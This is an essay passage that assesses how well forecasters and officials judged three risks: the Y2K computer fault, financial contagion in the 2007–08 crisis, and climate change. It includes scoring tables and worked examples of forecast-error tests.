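| International Y2K Cooperation Center | – | $200 billion, private organisations only |

The Commerce Department's figure works out at $365 per American, or about 1 per cent of one year's national output. Spending peaked at around $30 billion a year in 1998 and 1999. Thomas puts the world total at $300 billion to $500 billion but says the evidence for it is poor. The total is hard to estimate partly because many organisations replaced old equipment that they would soon have replaced anyway.

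Y2K failures began before 1 January 2000. In the last days of December 1999, card terminals in British shops rejected valid cards because the terminals looked four working days ahead, and retailers said they had lost $5 million in sales. After midnight on 31 December, a botched Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, and for several days it received only a trickle of data from five satellites. In the United States, a fault at a bank delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. A South Korean court summoned 170 people to appear in January 1900.

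Some reported failures may be exaggerated. Thomas lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns, citing a news item that is no longer online. In its section on American utilities, the Senate committee lists minor faults in non-safety systems at seven nuclear plants. It also lists a system failure at a Ukrainian plant that cut power generation by 45 per cent. The committee had not checked every incident itself, and it thought that organisations had not disclosed most failures.

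The most serious known harm went unnoticed for months. From January 2000, software in nine British hospitals miscalculated pregnant women's ages, and more than 150 women received wrong Down's syndrome screening results. Some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. Nobody realised there was an error until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed how many babies were being born with the condition.

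### Those who did little

The economist John Quiggin was one of the few public sceptics before the event. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argued that most of the money had been wasted, because places that did little fared about as well as those that did a lot. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and he wrote that Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem. Small firms and schools that had not prepared reopened in January with few or no problems. He thought most organisations should have protected the few systems that could not be allowed to stop and used "fix on failure" for the rest, repairing faults as they appeared.

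Quiggin also thought that people could have known this by mid-1999. Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of failures would occur during 1999, 10 per cent on 1 January 2000 and 55 per cent later that year, or a little under two failures in 2000 for each one in 1999. Since nobody had reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

The quiet year was good evidence about office software, which often works with future dates and so would have failed early. It was weaker evidence about machinery that only reads the current date, and Gartner expected failures of embedded systems to jump at the turn of the year. Tests on the machines were more informative. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates and only about three of those had a fault. Late in 1999, test results implied that 0.001 per cent of embedded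 chips would fail, compared with forecasts of 2 to 3 per cent a year earlier.

Italy is a less clear example than it looks. In figures from the International Y2K Cooperation Center that Thomas quotes, Italy spent $97 per telephone line on Y2K in 1999, against $195 in the United States. The center used telephone lines as a rough stand-in for the number of computers. But most American spending came earlier. IDC's total of $134 billion for the United States comes to about $780 per line, so if Italy spent nothing before 1999, the Americans spent about eight times as much. Italy's failures were nuisances: courthouse computers got prisoners' dates wrong by a century, and a court in Bari accidentally erased its data for 1999. Nothing suggests that Italians suffered anything like eight times the harm that Americans did.

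Defenders of the repair work reply that the late starters benefited from the early ones. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, the cost of repairing a line of code fell from $1 or $2 in 1996 to a few pennies, because programmers had developed accurate tools for finding dates. Early starters had also discovered which kinds of machinery contained risky chips, so others didn't have to test everything again. Multinationals also helped, as when Motorola paid overtime to support paging and radio networks in Italy over New Year.

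The Senate committee's own list of failures supports this reply. Some shops charged customers twice because they had not installed a free upgrade to their card software, and a small trucking firm in Portland couldn't open its accounts for a similar reason. These firms could wait until something broke to fix it because a supplier had already written the fix. Quiggin answers that if relying on other people's work was so effective, Australia should have done it too. He is probably right about Australia, but not every country could have waited, because somebody had to pay to develop the tools.

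Another reply is that poorly prepared countries did more than outsiders noticed. When the UN first brought national Y2K officials together in December 1998, about 120 countries sent delegates, and the White House coordinator, John Koskinen, thought half of them weren't sure why they were there. By June 1999 more than 170 countries attended, and nearly all had started serious work on their critical systems. The Senate committee thought it had underestimated how much these countries repaired in the last two months of the year. Some turned their clocks back, which postponed the fault, and in other places staff switched to manual operation.

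Defenders also say that faults went unreported. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents on the cooperation center's website, although reliable news services had found some in each. Bennett told the Senate that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. According to the committee's list, more than 15 per cent of small businesses in France had malfunctions, while surveys suggested that about 5 per cent of private firms in Britain did. If the figures are comparable, which is doubtful, preparation cut the number of faults by about two-thirds. But hidden faults can't have been very harmful on average, or customers would have noticed them.

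The last reply is that rich countries spent more because they depended more on computers. That may explain some of the gap between Sweden's $318 per line and Bulgaria's $2. Quiggin calls this absurd for Italy, where computers were widespread. He adds that countries with older machines should have had more two-digit dates and therefore more trouble. The analysts may have mainly misjudged how quickly people could make repairs. Koskinen thought that exaggerating the problem's size had misled fewer people than exaggerating how hard it would be to largely fix it.

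### Was the money well spent?

Both sides agree that the fault was real. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired, and a Swedish nuclear reactor shut down when engineers set its clocks to 2000. Twenty-five years later, in the comments on his blog post *Y2K*, Quiggin agreed that the repair effort had succeeded for large organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates.

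Alarm in 1997 was also reasonable. Research that year found faults in about 5 per cent of embedded systems and in at least half of the more sophisticated ones. Chrysler turned the clocks forward at an assembly plant and found that the security system would let nobody in or out. When Thomas addressed 60 IT directors from one large British group, none was confident that they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors. A payroll system full of two-digit years was nearly certain to fail, so almost any affordable repair was worth making. But the evidence never supported predictions that society would collapse, and Thomas accepts that suppliers, consultants, headline writers and some religious sects exaggerated the threat. The earlier mistake was waiting so long. Quiggin says people in computing had known about the fault since the 1980s, when writing new programs with four-digit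 years would have cost very little.

It is much less clear that the last part of the spending was worthwhile. The Senate committee judged the whole effort justified on the testimony and research it had seen in 1998 and early 1999. That is a good defence of the money committed by then, but not of decisions made in the second half of 1999, when the evidence had improved. IDC put American spending in 1999 at $34 billion. Some of this paid for testing repaired systems, which would have been foolish to cut, but some went on replacing equipment that worked. Thomas says suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, and Quiggin remembers advice to check microwave ovens.

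The threshold for action has to be set separately for each system. If 15 per cent of small firms would have had a malfunction without preparation, a precaution was worth buying only if it cost less than 15 per cent of the damage a malfunction would do. A shop that risked only a morning without its till could not justify an expensive new computer. A hospital laboratory could justify extensive checking at the same probability, because a mistake could harm patients and stay hidden for months, and waiting to fix a system until it fails works only if someone notices the failure.

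People working on Y2K programmes who expected little disruption sometimes had reasons not to say so. According to Umpleby, a management scholar, the manager of a large British project kept quiet about his view that the effects would be small because he needed top management's support to get changes made.

Defenders also point to side benefits. Many organisations made their first complete list of the computer systems they owned, and boards began to take IT seriously. Chatham House's *2000s* (2015) credits the scare with refocusing IT in Britain. These gains are real but hard to value, and some of the money would probably have gone to new systems anyway. The rush also caused problems. Thomas mentions an Australian utility whose replacement system left it unable to bill accurately. It ran out of money, and the state government rescued it. An American clothing chain, Lamonts Apparel, partly blamed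 the cost of Y2K work when it filed for bankruptcy.

Y2K differed from pandemics and ozone depletion in ways that made a large response easy. Everyone knew the date, so managers couldn't put the work off indefinitely, and engineers could test systems by setting their clocks forward. Programmers already knew how to repair the fault. Each firm that paid for repairs protected its own business, whereas a country that gave up CFCs had to rely on other countries to do the same. Legal liability also pushed spending up. From 1997, auditors warned companies that they might not approve their accounts without evidence that critical systems would work. Quiggin argues that in the United States, a firm that skipped repairs and whose systems then failed was almost sure to lose in court, while nobody sued over unnecessary spending.

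The scores below cover different parts of the problem separately because a single score would average a long delay with a late rush. No government has published a serious evaluation of costs and benefits, so the scale of the response for small firms and minor devices can only be given as a range.

| Part of the problem | Forecast of harm | Timing of response | Scale of response | Who erred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
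| New software, 1980s to 1995 | Too low | About ten years late | Too small | Software makers and senior managers |
| Critical systems in large organisations, 1996–99 | Too high for embedded chips; about right for business software | Late, but in time | About right | Few, by this stage |
| Small firms, schools and minor devices, 1998–99 | Too high | Too early; most could have waited for faults to appear | Somewhat too large to mostly wasted | Consultants, suppliers, auditors and governments |
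| Countries that started late | Too high, mainly in forecasts by outsiders | Late, but mostly in time | Slightly too small to about right | Foreign analysts and officials |

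## Financial contagion

Unlike the Y2K fault, which had a known date and a known repair, a financial crisis has no known date, and people disagree about the cure even afterwards. But economists have published thousands of dated forecasts of growth, inflation and interest rates, so researchers can test statistically whether forecasters adjust their predictions too little or too much.

Financial contagion is the spread of distress from one firm, market or country to others, including some that held little of the asset that first lost value. The standard example is the crisis of 2007 and 2008, which began in one part of the American mortgage market.

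### How the losses spread

Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with weak credit records. By 2007 they made up roughly an eighth of American home loans by value, and banks had packaged many of them into securities sold around the world. American house prices peaked in 2006. By the middle of 2007, rising defaults had caused several hedge funds and mortgage companies in the United States and Europe to fail.

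Many holders of mortgage securities had bought them with money borrowed for a few days or weeks. Suppose a fund owns securities worth 100, bought with 4 of its own money and 96 of overnight loans, and its lenders require its own money to make up at least 4 per cent of what it holds. If prices fall by 1 per cent, the securities are worth 99 and the fund's own money shrinks to 3. It can then hold only 75, so it has to sell 24. If nervous lenders raise the requirement to 6 per cent, it can hold only 50 and has to sell 49, about half of what it owns.

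Those sales push prices down for everyone else who holds the same securities. A second fund that bought no mortgages still loses money if it owns the corporate bonds that the first fund is selling to raise cash, and its own lenders then ask for more collateral. These demands are prudent for each lender but together make the losses larger.

The crisis spread through fear, because nobody knew who held the bad loans. On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds, saying it could no longer value their mortgage securities. Banks became reluctant to lend to one another. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, had almost no American subprime loans, but it depended on the markets for most of its funding and had to ask the Bank of England for help in September. Its depositors queued in the street to withdraw their money.

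Between March and September 2008 the American government helped rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns and the mortgage giants Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, went bankrupt on 15 September. A day later a money market fund that held Lehman's debt could no longer repay its customers in full. Investors had thought such funds were as safe as bank accounts, and they now pulled hundreds of billions of dollars out of similar funds, which then lent less to ordinary companies. Lending across borders fell sharply, and the crisis reached emerging markets.

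Contagion wasn't the only cause of the harm, though. Some of the countries that suffered most had built up similar risks at home, with fast-growing consumer debt, heavily indebted banks and booms in house and share prices, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011). So it is hard to say how much of the harm came from America and how much from these domestic risks.

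### What officials expected

On 28 March 2007 Ben Bernanke, chair of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress that the effect of the subprime trouble on the wider economy "seems likely to be contained" (Federal Reserve, 2007). He might well have been right if only the direct losses had mattered, but his forecast left out forced selling and fear, much as the ozone models had left out reactions on cloud surfaces.

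The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its members' economies, had a clear duty to warn them. Its independent evaluators examined what it had told members between 2004 and 2007. In its September 2004 report on financial stability, the IMF wrote that it was "hard to see" where threats to the whole system could come from in the short term. In its main economic forecast of April 2007, it predicted that world growth would stay strong and said that risks had declined. After markets seized up that summer, its economists still thought that large banks could withstand the worst. In the spring of 2008 they estimated that losses might reach $1 trillion, which senior officials in some rich countries called alarmist. That summer the IMF's managers said that the worst news was behind them. By the spring of 2009 the IMF had raised its estimate to about $4 trillion.

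The evaluators also found that the IMF had given bad advice, praising America's light regulation and pressing Germany and Canada, whose banks were more conservative, to innovate or earn more. Iceland's banks had grown from about 100 per cent of national output in 2003 to almost 1,000 per cent, yet IMF staff still called the country's prospects "enviable" in 2007. Its three largest banks collapsed in 2008.

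For years, much of the IMF's concern was that large trade imbalances could end in a sudden fall of the dollar and a jump in interest rates. When the financial crisis came, investors instead bought dollars for safety, and global interest rates fell to new lows. The IMF missed a real threat and repeatedly warned of one that didn't materialize, but its optimistic headlines reflect only the first error.

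The IMF did better with poorer countries. After the crises of the 1990s it had built a tool for spotting vulnerable emerging economies. Using data from September 2007, the tool rated every emerging economy that later asked for a rescue programme as medium or high risk. A tool can catch all such countries by flagging enough of them, so the share of flagged countries that stayed out of trouble also matters. The tool left out rich countries, and some senior staff told the evaluators it would have been uncomfortable to tell those governments they were on the list.

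### The people who warned

Raghuram Rajan was the IMF's chief economist when he gave the best-known warning, at a conference of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2005. Rajan (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, argued that fund managers had an incentive to take risks that rarely go wrong but are disastrous when they do. Selling insurance against companies' defaults, for example, brings in steady premiums and looks like skill until a company defaults. Managers also had reason to copy one another, since a manager who loses money along with everyone else has an excuse. If many held the same hidden risk, a fall in prices would hit them all at once.

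Rajan also doubted whether banks could still calm a panic. When the market for short-term company debt froze in 1998, nervous investors had moved their money into banks, which lent it back to the companies. By 2005, he said, banks relied on markets to offset their complicated risks, so banks themselves might look unsafe in the next panic. He suggested supervising hedge funds more closely and having managers keep perhaps a tenth of their pay in the assets they managed until a year after they left.

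This is close to what happened two years later, but Rajan claimed only a "greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown". Kohn (2005), in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, gave the mainstream reply. Donald Kohn, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, defended what he called the Greenspan doctrine, after the Fed's chairman at the time. This was the view that private interest and new technology in a stable economy would leave people better off.

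William White, who ran the economics department of the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, had a broader worry. In *Is price stability enough?* (2006), he argued that central banks could hit their inflation targets while financial problems built up. When interest rates stay low for long, debts and asset prices move far from their historical norms. They usually return, and spending falls as they do. In *Procyclicality in the financial system* (2006), however, White called such an outcome "only a possibility".

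These warners were largely right about the mechanism but vague about the odds. The evaluators' list of others who saw trouble coming is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they compiled it after the crash, by the same backward search that produced the *Late lessons* histories. Better evidence comes from inside the IMF, where a team of experts described in 2006 how falling house prices could hurt banks that owned American mortgage securities, and how uncertainty about who bore the risk could lead to contagion. Nobody followed up on their work. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that staff had ignored or misread available figures on credit growth and household debt, and that they later produced the $1 trillion estimate without extra access to data. It concluded that lack of data was not the core problem.

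### Could anyone have put a number on it?

Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. When credit and asset prices had both grown fast over the previous three years, in either the business or the household sector, a country had about a 40 per cent chance of entering a financial crisis within the next three years. The chance was about 7 per cent when neither had grown unusually fast.

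Suppose a crisis costs 10 per cent of a year's output and tighter limits on borrowing would halve the damage. In normal times, when the chance of a crisis is 7 per cent, the limits save an expected 0.35 per cent of a year's output. After a boom, when the chance is 40 per cent, they save an expected 2 per cent, so a government should be willing to pay nearly six times as much for them.

Nobody had the 40 per cent figure in 2005, and a researcher who knows about the 2008 crisis can look for indicators that fit it. In 2009 IMF staff showed that a new version of their tool, using only data available in 2006, would have rated the United States, Britain and Iceland as high risk, but they had built that version after watching those countries' banks fail. By 2002, however, Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe of the Bank for International Settlements were already arguing that rapid credit growth combined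 with soaring asset prices was a warning sign. Officials could therefore have put the risk well above "small", though they could not have known when a crisis would come or how far it would spread.

### How few recessions forecasters see coming

Recessions are more common than financial crises, so they give a larger sample. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They counted any year in which output fell as a recession, which gave 153 recessions and 1,153 other years. The table shows the consensus, which is the average forecast of private economists.

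| When economists made the forecast | Recessions they missed, of 153 | Recessions they wrongly predicted, in 1,153 other years |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 69 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 35 | 33 |

The IMF's own forecasts were almost identical. Andrew Brigden, an economist at a private consultancy, found a worse record for the IMF over a longer period. It was predicting fewer than a quarter of downturns by the spring of the year they occurred, according to BNN Bloomberg (2019), compared with about half in An and colleagues' data. The gap may be because he included very small economies, such as Nauru.

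This count is weaker evidence of underreaction than it looks. A growth forecast is usually an average over possible outcomes. An economist who sees a one-in-eight chance that output will fall by 3 per cent, and otherwise expects growth of 4 per cent, should forecast growth of about 3 per cent. She will miss every recession without making a mistake. Counting only the years that ended badly also guarantees that forecasts will look too optimistic.

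An and colleagues found that forecasters cut their forecasts in small steps, each followed by another in the same direction, which means that they didn't make full use of the news when it arrived. Forecasters also missed booms, and even in December of a boom year the average forecast was about 1.5 percentage points too low. Their errors therefore leaned toward predicting little change, which looks like complacency when the economy worsens and gloom when it improves.

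Optimistic forecasts can cause harm as well as fail to warn of it. Beaudry and Willems (2018), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, found that recessions and government debt problems were more likely in countries whose growth the IMF had earlier overestimated. One plausible reason is that people borrow against income they never receive.

### A test for underreaction

Economists have a formal test that doesn't depend on picking out bad years. If forecasters make full use of new information, their latest revision should say nothing about the error they are about to make. So the test takes many forecasts and fits the line

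outcome − new forecast = *a* + *b* × (new forecast − old forecast).

If *b* is zero, forecasters revised their forecasts by the right amount on average. A positive *b* means outcomes tend to lie further in the direction of the revision, so forecasters revised too little, and a negative *b* means they revised too much. The following example uses four invented years of growth forecasts, in per cent.

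| Year | Old forecast | New forecast | Revision | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 2.9 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.3 | −0.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | +0.7 | 3.3 | +0.6 |

Revisions and errors both average zero here, so *b* is the sum of revision times error (1.62) divided by the sum of squared revisions (1.78), or about 0.9. For every point by which these forecasters revised their forecasts, they should have revised them by nearly another point. They updated too slowly, but they weren't too optimistic or too pessimistic overall, since their errors cancel out.

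Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko ran this test in the *American Economic Review* in 2015, using a long-running survey of American professional forecasters. For the average inflation forecast, *b* was about 1.2, so the consensus typically moved a little under half as far as it should have. They attributed this to information reaching people slowly or with noise, without assuming that anyone was irrational.

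Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, Yueran Ma and Andrei Shleifer applied the same test to both individual and average forecasts in the same journal in 2020. The average forecast again moved too little for most of the variables, but individual forecasts typically moved too far.

Both can be true because each forecaster has different evidence. Suppose two economists expect growth of 2 per cent, when in fact it will be −2 per cent. Each has private evidence, such as conversations with client firms, and moves her forecast by half of what that evidence suggests.

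| | Change her evidence suggests | Revision | New forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist A | −10 | −5 | −3 | −2 | +1 |
| Economist B | +2 | +1 | 3 | −2 | −5 |
| Average | −4 | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Both economists' errors have the opposite sign to their revisions, which indicates overreaction, while the average forecast's error has the same sign as its revision, which indicates underreaction. Each economist's evidence is so noisy that she should have given it a weight of less than a half. If growth typically moves by 4 points and the evidence typically misses by 6, the best weight is 16/(16 + 36), or about 0.3. But averaging their evidence cancels most of the noise, so the average should have received far more weight than either economist could safely give her own evidence.

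A slow consensus forecast doesn't prove that experts are complacent, because the consensus can be slow even when each forecaster overreacts. The evidence also suggests that lone forecasters' big swings are often too big while the mainstream view lags. But it comes from routine forecasts of things like inflation, and warnings of a catastrophe may work differently.

### Alarms that came to nothing

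Unlike consensus forecasts, models built to predict crises tend to raise too many false alarms. Suppose a model catches 80 per cent of crises and wrongly flags 20 per cent of quiet years, and that a crisis begins in 4 per cent of years. In 1,000 country-years, the model would catch 32 of 40 crises and wrongly flag 192 of 960 quiet years, so about six in seven alarms would be false. The model could still be useful, because a flagged year has a 14 per cent chance of a crisis instead of 4 per cent. The signal that Greenwood and colleagues found is much better, but about 60 per cent of the time it appears, no crisis follows within three years.

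A well-known recent false alarm was the recession forecast for the United States in 2023. The Federal Reserve was raising interest rates at the fastest pace in four decades to bring down inflation. Short-term rates had also risen above long-term ones, which had happened before every American recession since the 1950s, with only one clear false signal. In October 2022 the economists whom the *Wall Street Journal* surveyed put the chance of a recession within a year at 63 per cent on average, and a Bloomberg model gave a probability of 100 per cent. The following spring, the Federal Reserve's own staff forecast a mild recession. Instead, the economy grew by almost 3 per cent in 2023.

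A year without a recession refutes a forecast that put the chance at 100 per cent, but not one that put it at 63 per cent. Policy may also have helped. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the government protected all its depositors and the Federal Reserve offered other banks emergency loans, which may have stopped a run from spreading. But forecasters seem to have misjudged mainly how much households could keep spending and how quickly supply would recover from the pandemic.

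An and colleagues' method would probably not have counted the 2023 recession warnings as a false alarm, because average growth forecasts for that year stayed slightly above zero even as most of the same economists thought a recession likely. Their figure of 8 wrong predictions in 1,153 years is therefore too low as a measure of how often economists worry needlessly.

### Overreacting on purpose

Once the panic began, central banks responded on a huge scale. Maor argues that they deliberately overreacted. They followed the journalist Walter Bagehot's 1873 rule that in a panic a central bank should lend freely, at a high rate, to anyone with good collateral. Nobody can value collateral reliably in a panic, so central banks that follow the rule must be willing to lend too much. Within a month of Lehman's failure, Congress similarly approved $700 billion for the banking crisis. It cut the sum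 to $475 billion in 2010, once the banks were stable.

The large government response after Lehman Brothers failed was probably not an overreaction, judged against the best response visible at the time. A big promise that stops a run may cost little, because frightened people no longer ask for their money. The US government eventually recovered most of what it spent from the $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program. The smaller response before Lehman failed looks more like the error. For example, the European Central Bank was still raising interest rates in July 2008.

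The better argument for overreaction is that such rescues encourage investors to take more risk in the next boom. Borio and Lowe (2004), in *Securing sustainable price stability*, found that, where central banks had responded to financial imbalances at all, they had cut rates more than usual when booms collapsed but had not raised them more than usual as booms built up. If investors expect this pattern and take more risk because of it, then weak action in the boom and generous action in the bust are parts of the same mistake, and the generous action makes the weak action more harmful.

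Some critics of the rescue raised a false alarm. In November 2010, economists and investors warned in an open letter that the Federal Reserve's bond purchases risked inflation and a debased currency. Inflation stayed low for the next ten years.

### A warning still open

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November 2026 included a new warning about contagion. The Bank's committee called borrowing for artificial intelligence "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and said this made stress in one area more likely to spread to another. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the committee expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice last year's total and about 8 per cent of all bonds from financially strong companies. The committee also described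 a familiar risk, that heavily indebted funds could be forced to sell and pass their losses back to the banks that lend to them.

This warning was in the headline, unlike the IMF's warnings before 2007. But in the same document, the committee judged British banks resilient and noted that recent shocks had barely spread between markets. It gave no probability and no date, so neither a crash nor ten quiet years would clearly show whether it had been too worried or not worried enough.

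### Scores

The table has separate scores for the boom, the panic and the rescue because the same central banks erred in different directions as the crisis went on.

| Episode | Forecast of harm | Timing of response | Scale of response | Who erred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit boom, 2004 to mid-2007 | Too low for banks; too high for a dollar crash | Years late | Too small | IMF, central banks and regulators |
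| Spread of losses, mid-2007 to September 2008 | Too low | Emergency loans prompt; repair of banks late | Too small | The same bodies, and bank managers |
| Rescue, from September 2008 | Inflation too high among some critics | Prompt in the United States, slower in the euro area | Very large on purpose; mostly defensible | European Central Bank early on; some outside critics |
| Recessions in 63 countries, 1992–2014 | Too low, with booms missed too | Forecasts revised too slowly | Not scored | Private and official forecasters alike |
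| US recession forecast for 2023 | Too high | No special response | Not scored | Private forecasters and Federal Reserve staff |
| AI borrowing, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

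## Climate change

Scientists have forecast the rise in temperature fairly well since the 1970s, so governments have less of an excuse on climate change than officials who misjudged the banks in 2007, who could say that forecasts had misled them. The sun warms the ground, which gives off heat, and carbon dioxide in the air absorbs some of that heat before it reaches space. Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide, much of which stays in the air for centuries, so a late response leaves the extra gas in place. The world's long-term average temperature is now 1.4 °C higher than before industrialisation, according to a September report by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) covered in the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2026).

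### Fifty years of temperature forecasts

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, searched for older papers that projected global temperature and gave the carbon dioxide levels behind the projection. They found 14 projections in 11 papers from 1970 to 1993, and added the main projections from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, for a total of 17. They compared each projection's warming trend from publication to 2017 with five sets of measurements. They called a projection consistent if the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the projected and measured trends included zero.

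Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the measurements. Four overestimated warming and three underestimated it, so the errors hardly leaned either way.

A projection can fail because the modellers misjudged how the climate responds, or because they misjudged how much people would emit. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues also compared warming with forcing, which is the extra heating from greenhouse gases and other human influences, in watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts, so they calculated

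warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing).

Suppose a modeller expected forcing to rise by 1.5 watts and the world to warm by 0.9 °C, but forcing rose by 1 watt and the world warmed by 0.6 °C. The temperature forecast was 50 per cent too high. Yet the formula gives 2.2 °C per doubling for both the forecast and the outcome, so the modeller misjudged emissions but correctly estimated how much the climate warms in response to forcing. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations.

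The best-known error came from James Hansen, a NASA scientist who published three scenarios in 1988. The one he thought perhaps the most plausible projected about 50% more warming than occurred, largely because methane and CFCs increased less than he had assumed. The Montreal Protocol was part of the reason CFCs increased less, so some of the error was due to successful prevention.

Some of the early successes were partly luck. Several modellers in the 1970s left out the ocean's slow uptake of heat, which made their simulated world warm too quickly, but they also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, and the two errors roughly cancelled. However, the comparison is mildly biased against the models, because they report air temperature everywhere, while the measurements use water temperature at sea, which has risen a little more slowly.

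### Since the record heat of 2023

That evaluation stops in 2017, and global temperature reached record highs in both 2023 and 2024. In March 2026, Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf published an analysis that removed the estimated effects of volcanoes, the sun and El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that recurs every few years. They found that the world had warmed by about 0.35 °C per decade since 2015, up from about 0.2 °C before, according to Space Daily's *The danger now is not only that the planet is warming* (2026).

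Statisticians disagree about how firm the evidence is that global warming is accelerating. *Remarks on the acceleration of global warming and the imminent breach* (2026) describes a 2024 study that found no significant surge after accounting for the clustering of warm years. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, repeated his tests as the record grew longer. Acceleration became detectable in mid-2023 in one American dataset, late 2023 in another and mid-2024 in a European one, but not yet in the other two. The statistical tests may also understate how much the climate varies naturally, a concern that *The kinematics of global warming* (2026) leaves open.

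Forecasters expected some acceleration, so faster warming alone doesn't show that they were wrong. Sulphur pollution reflects sunlight and hides part of the warming, and China and the shipping industry have cut it sharply. In the IPCC's middle scenario of 2021, the world warms by about 0.25 °C per decade over the next few decades. If Foster and Rahmstorf are right, the actual rate is about 0.1 °C per decade higher. Ten years is a short time in which to establish such a small difference, so for now recent projections seem to have been about right or slightly too low. The difference matters more for deadlines, because the last 0.1 °C before 1.5 °C would take five years at the old rate of 0.2 °C per decade and less than three at the new one.

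### Ice and sea level

Forecasts of what warming does to ice and oceans have been less accurate. In 2007 Julienne Stroeve and colleagues found that the area of Arctic sea ice left each September had shrunk by about 7.8 per cent per decade since 1953, three times as fast as in the average model. But in 2025 Mark England and colleagues found no statistically significant decline over the previous 20 years and attributed the pause mainly to natural variation. Natural variation may therefore also have made the models' earlier underestimate look larger than it was.

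Sea-level forecasts have erred in both directions. In 1990 the IPCC expected a rise of about 20 centimetres by 2030, which now looks too high, since satellites measured roughly 10 centimetres between 1993 and 2024. In 2007 Rahmstorf and others found that the projections in its 2001 report had so far been too low. That year the IPCC gave a range of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century but left out any speeding up of ice-sheet flow into the sea, because it could not agree on a number. Many readers took 59 centimetres as a ceiling. By 2021 the upper end of the IPCC's main range was about a metre.

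Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer argued in 2013 that scientists err "on the side of least drama" because they value restraint and dispassion, and so ask for more proof of an alarming result than of a reassuring one. A panel that needs wide agreement may also leave out whatever its members can't yet quantify. One of their cases was the possible disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

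This account predicts that assessments will run low on average, and the evidence for that is mixed. Brysse and colleagues discussed selected cases and acknowledged that some assessments had been too high. In its 2007 volume on impacts, the IPCC claimed that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, which it had to withdraw in 2010. Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues (2025) made a more useful check by comparing the IPCC's middle projection from the mid-1990s, which implied a sea-level rise of about 8 centimetres over 30 years, with the actual rise of about 9. The projected total was close, but the IPCC had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres.

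The idea that scientists err on the side of least drama therefore seems to fit some parts of the forecast better than the whole. Scientists have tended to underestimate processes they could not yet model, such as the flow of ice sheets and the reactions on polar clouds that made the ozone hole. Where the physics was well understood, as with average temperature, Hausfather and colleagues' count shows little sign of underestimation.

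### Forecasts that ran too high

The largest error toward overreaction concerned emissions. In 2011 modellers published a high-emission scenario called RCP8.5, in which coal use grows about fivefold this century and the world warms by almost 5 °C by 2100. It came from the upper end of the published scenarios without climate policy, but many researchers and journalists presented it as "business as usual", the future to expect if governments did nothing more. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this was misleading, since coal use had stopped growing quickly and renewable energy had become cheap.

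Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied the same year that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had followed RCP8.5 to within about 1 per cent, and that the scenario remained useful for planning up to 2050. That is a reasonable defence of using RCP8.5 for the near term, when the scenarios hardly diverge, but it does not justify studies that described the end of the century under RCP8.5 as the likely result of present policy. When countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the world was on course for around 4 °C of warming, according to the newspaper Dawn. UNEP now puts that figure at 2.8 °C. Some of the fall reflects policy, so the older estimate was not entirely wrong.

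Some climate models also warm too much. About a fifth of those built for the IPCC's 2021 report warmed by more than 5 °C when modellers doubled carbon dioxide, while the IPCC judged 2.5 to 4 °C likely. The IPCC corrected for this by giving more weight to models that matched past warming. In 2022 Hausfather and others warned in *Nature* that simply averaging all the models would exaggerate future harm. But Gunnar Myhre and colleagues (2025) found that the least sensitive models fail to reproduce the build-up of heat that satellites have measured since 2001.

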